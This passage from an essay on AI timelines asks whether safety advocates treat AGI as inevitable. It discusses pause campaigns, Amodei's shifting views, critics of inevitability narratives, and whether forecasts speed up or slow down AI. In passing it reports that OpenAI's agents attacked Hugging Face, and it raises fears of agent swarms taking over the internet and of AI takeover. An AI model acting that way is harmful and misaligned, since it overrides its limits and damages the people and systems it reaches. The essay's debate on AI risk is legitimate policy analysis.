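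Some older arguments also favoured leaving the pace alone. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested in 2015, in a passage that Grace quotes, that advanced AI might protect people from other global catastrophes. If the world survived the dangers of AI, its earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to those other catastrophes. Their risk is the hazard h in the waiting rule, and it favours speed only if it is large or safety research is slow. Other people preferred to shift effort from dangerous research to safer research, which they called differential progress. This shift could delay the deadline without anyone having to campaign for delay.

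### From an open letter to a staff petition

The charge of neglect was soon out of date. In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a pause wasn't enough and that people needed to shut down AI development. Campaigners founded PauseAI the same year to organise protests and lobby politicians. By 2024 MIRI, which had worked on alignment theory for well over a decade, had made a worldwide halt its main aim, and its draft treaty followed in 2025.

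No leading company paused because of the letter, but its demand spread. In March 2026 protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the rally and argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants. Few people would have raised that political concern when the plan was to solve alignment in time.

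By July, people at the AI companies had joined the demand. The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that society "may need the option to buy time". Amodei signed it, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Another signer was DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, whom Alexander had named in 2022 as an early believer in AI safety who went on to build AI.

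None of this shows how the whole field divides its time. Many safety researchers still work on alignment at AI companies and take no part in campaigns, and the July statement asked only for the means to slow AI. Still, it is wrong to say in 2026 that safety advocates never consider delay, because their best-known demands include calls for it.

### Amodei's bus

Of the people who warn about AI, Amodei, the head of an AI company, has most plainly stated that its progress is inevitable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he called that progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He also wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," because he thought people could still choose the order in which they built things and how they introduced them.

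Seventeen months later, in his November essay, Amodei wrote that people had to slow AI development as well as steer it. He had seen no good use for a pause in 2023, but he now thought the industry needed more time because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

He still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", meaning that people can't stop and shouldn't even if they could. His reasons mostly concern whether stopping would be desirable. But in January 2026 he had said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it. That is hard to reconcile with "undesirable", unless in November he meant only a pause that some countries ignored.

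Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also admits that Anthropic influences when powerful AI will arrive. A leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still holds that no choice will prevent powerful AI from arriving. He has a commercial reason to believe this, because his company makes its money by building that AI, but the belief could still be true.

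### Critics who call inevitability a sales story

Outside the safety community, people who criticize claims of inevitability mostly direct that criticism at technology companies. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, observe that supporters and critics alike present AI as unstoppable. The linguist Emily Bender called the companies' version "a bid to steal our agency", in a podcast that Humbert quotes in *AI is not inevitable*. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #187* says of the idea that people can only adapt: "This is not analysis. It is a business strategy." Companies have a motive to promote this idea, because customers, staff and regulators are easier to deal with if they think resistance is pointless.

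Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* extends the criticism to warnings of disaster. It points out that the people who talk most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and describes the warnings of Altman and Musk as "politics masked as predictions". This fairly describes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't apply to an advocate who sells no AI and wants governments to ban what he predicts.

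Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, make the charge more carefully. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), they argue that people who expect AGI turn a speculative assumption into a constraint on every other policy, rather than treating AGI as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided". They say the public then asks how to align the superintelligence it assumes is coming, and stops asking what kinds of AI it wants and who should build them. They think this draws attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and data centres' strain on water supplies.

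Yudkowsky wrote his article in Time to demand a shutdown, so he was treating AGI as an outcome that policy can avoid. Their footnote cites the article as a pessimistic form of technological determinism, but the example counts against them. A person can think a disaster very likely but not inevitable, and people usually campaign against disasters of that kind.

Müller and Spielkamp have stronger evidence about money. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that the British government and others back a similar programme. Funders who spend mainly on alignment prepare for AGI more than they contest it. But in the same paper, Müller and Spielkamp complain that Open Philanthropy paid for a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who later led the Senate's work on AI policy. A funder convinced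 that politics can't affect AI would have had no reason to pay for one.

The complaint about language also has some merit. Advocates often say that AGI will arrive in so many years without adding that this assumes nobody slows it down. Until last August, even the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its dates assumed this. A voter who reads such a date could reasonably conclude that she has no influence over it.

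Some critics reject the forecasts altogether. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) objects to the "veneer of inevitability" that talk of AGI lends to the industry, and cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the acceleration of the past year. It is also about when or whether AGI will arrive, and advocates could be wrong about that without believing that the date is beyond anyone's control.

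### What one researcher can change

The best defense against the charge of fatalism is that most people can't move the deadline by themselves, so they are right to plan around it. That defense doesn't work for a government, because a government can move the deadline.

Suppose 5,000 people do frontier capability research, 500 work on alignment, and dangerous AI is four years away. Suppose also that progress in each field is proportional to its number of researchers. If one capability researcher resigns and nobody replaces her, she delays the deadline by about seven hours (four years divided by 5,000). If she then joins the alignment researchers, she increases their output by one part in 500, which over four years equals almost three days of the whole group's work. With these invented numbers, her alignment work does about ten times as much good as the delay, so she loses little by ignoring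 the delay.

Career advice follows the same logic. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Recruiting school pupils and backing candidates for junior political offices are worth much more if the date is 2035 or later, because both take time to become useful. Detailed plans that rely on today's techniques matter most if the date is 2027.

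Forethought also offers a rule for choosing between the scenarios. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable with a date around 2035 than with one around 2027. Suppose someone thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later one. She should then focus on the earlier one only if she could lower the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers probably meet that condition, but that funders do more good by focusing on somewhat longer timelines because large sums take time to spend well. This is ordinary planning under uncertainty, like saving for retirement without knowing how long you will live.

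The 30% to 50% does not measure the gain from a deliberate delay. In Forethought's later scenarios, AI arrives late partly because it is hard to improve, so progress after full automation is also slower and institutions have longer to react. A pause would postpone the date without making AI harder to improve. As the previous section showed, it could even make progress faster afterwards.

### Whether forecasts are worth the trouble

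Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks that people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and that most new forecasts should not change what they do. She demands an indefinite pause until it is safe to go on, whether AGI is two years away or ten. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new estimate is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

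She also describes how forecasts lead people astray. Some drop a good project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a quicker one, which is usually worse. They act as if work counts only if they finish it before the median date, but half of the forecast's probability lies after that date, and a project does some good before it is complete.

The case for more forecasting is that most people, including many who will make the important decisions, don't yet believe that very capable AI could arrive this decade. A careful estimate might persuade a busy official. It may even weaken fatalism, since people can act on a specific forecast but not on a vague sense of doom.

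Elmore is right that nobody needs a precise date to support a pause, but designing a pause is easier with a rough estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive. In Gan's model, a pause that begins early lowers the danger and one that begins late can raise it, and an agreement may hold for only a year or two. A government that could pause for two years would want to know whether dangerous AI was two years away or fifteen.

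The charge of fatalism does not fit Elmore, who thinks her colleagues spend too much time predicting the date and too little trying to change it. Grace made a similar complaint in 2022.

### When many small contributors make the trend

The reply that one person can't move the date fails once enough people rely on it. In the example with 5,000 researchers, one resignation delays the deadline by about seven hours. If 2,500 resign, the rest need eight years instead of four. That is an average delay of 14 hours per resignation, because each departure matters more as fewer researchers remain. Yet each of the 2,500 could truthfully have said that her own work made almost no difference. The real delay would be shorter, because companies would hire replacements and give more of the work to AI agents.

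The July petition's signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is true, but the signatories included senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and those companies produce much of the trend that each of them treats as given. The companies can't simply agree to slow down, since competition law may forbid it and Chinese companies would carry on. The signatories could still do more than an isolated employee could. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. In the two-developer game, that kind of knowledge allows each side to hold back.

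Some people also have too much influence over the date to take it as given. The head of a frontier company decides how many chips go to capability research and, if the company is ahead, can delay the frontier by as much as its lead. A student may be right to take the date as given, but an organisation that advises thousands of students to do so influences how many of them will build AI, campaign against it or work on alignment. A funder with several hundred million dollars has similar influence.

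Grace objected to the word "we" in these discussions because people would say that "we" can't slow AI, since China would win or "our" friends at the companies would be upset, and then give up. She wanted to know who "we" were. People outside the safety community can act even if its members can't do so without betraying their friends, and someone might talk to the Chinese if Americans can't act alone.

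Someone who can't slow AI by her own labour may still help to slow it by changing a collective decision. Suppose a campaigner has a one in 1,000 chance of making the difference to a law that delays dangerous AI by two years. Her expected contribution is about 17 hours of delay, more than twice what the capability researcher achieved by resigning. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is about ten minutes. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that people should campaign.

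### Whether short forecasts bring AI closer

Forecasts of AI, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect what they predict, because investors and governments may act on them. Suppose that AI would take eight years with ordinary funding and four with much more, and that investors provide the extra money only if forecasters predict AI in less than five years. A forecast of four years would then come true because investors believed it, and so would a forecast of eight.

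Regulation can produce the opposite result. Suppose that AI will arrive in four years without a government pause and in ten with one, and that governments will pause only if forecasters say AI is less than five years away. A forecast of four years would then lead to a pause that delays AI to ten, while after a forecast of ten, governments would not pause and AI would arrive in four. No published date can be right unless the forecaster also states what she assumes governments will do.

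Many critics think the first pattern is the real one. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that the belief that someone else will build AI creates the race it is supposed to describe. The AI Now Institute writes, without measuring the effect, that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they make AI look all-powerful and worth having.

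The best evidence for the accusation is the history of the AI companies. Alexander points out that people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because of that worry. He thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Anthropic raised $580 million early on, most of it from people who believed its promise of safety and belonged to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which overlap and share a strong interest in AI risk. It is unclear how many years these companies took off the deadline, since Google and Facebook were already investing in AI and might have reached the same point a little later.

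The evidence about forecasts is weaker. A reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that company heads have a strong incentive to announce short timelines because they compete for investment. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna links promises of AGI to Stargate, OpenAI's vast data-centre project, and to the House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. These cases show that people use talk of AGI to justify spending and oppose regulation, but not what those people would have done without it. AI companies' growing revenue would have attracted a lot of money by itself.

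Money that follows an exciting forecast can also be wasted. AI Now Institute recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed by its own standards. If a similar disappointment today turned investors against AI, it might even postpone the deadline for alignment.

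Race rhetoric is easier to observe than its effects. Alberto reports that when Amodei proposed pacing AI development, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Global Times accused Washington of trying to preserve its monopoly. Both governments already talked this way, so the proposal may only have given them another occasion to do so. The AI Now Institute thinks warnings about risk also encouraged American export controls, though these controls do little to delay a dangerous system built in America.

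There is also some evidence that forecasts of short timelines cause delay. Amodei called for pacing partly because he feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, and two months later Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining. If he described his motives accurately, a forecast of imminent danger contributed to a short delay at one company. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence, because it paused after incidents had already happened. No government has yet passed a law to slow frontier AI.

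*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examines how rival accounts of AI risk shape governance decisions. It compares the accounts of people who stress existential risk, people who want to accelerate AI, and critical scholars. Research of this kind can trace an argument from an essay into a policy. Finding the argument's effect on the deadline would require other evidence, such as a comparison of investment plans and draft laws just before and just after a prominent forecast. Even then, it would be difficult to isolate the forecast's effect, because new models and company results often appear in the same weeks.

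The two effects probably work at different speeds. The largest companies added about $100 billion to their spending plans in the first half of 2026, while a law takes years to pass and enforce. A forecast that AI will arrive soon could therefore speed up its development at first, even if it later leads to rules that slow it down. This is conjecture, like most claims about the effects of forecasts, but it is a reason for anyone who publishes a short timeline to also say what could lengthen it.
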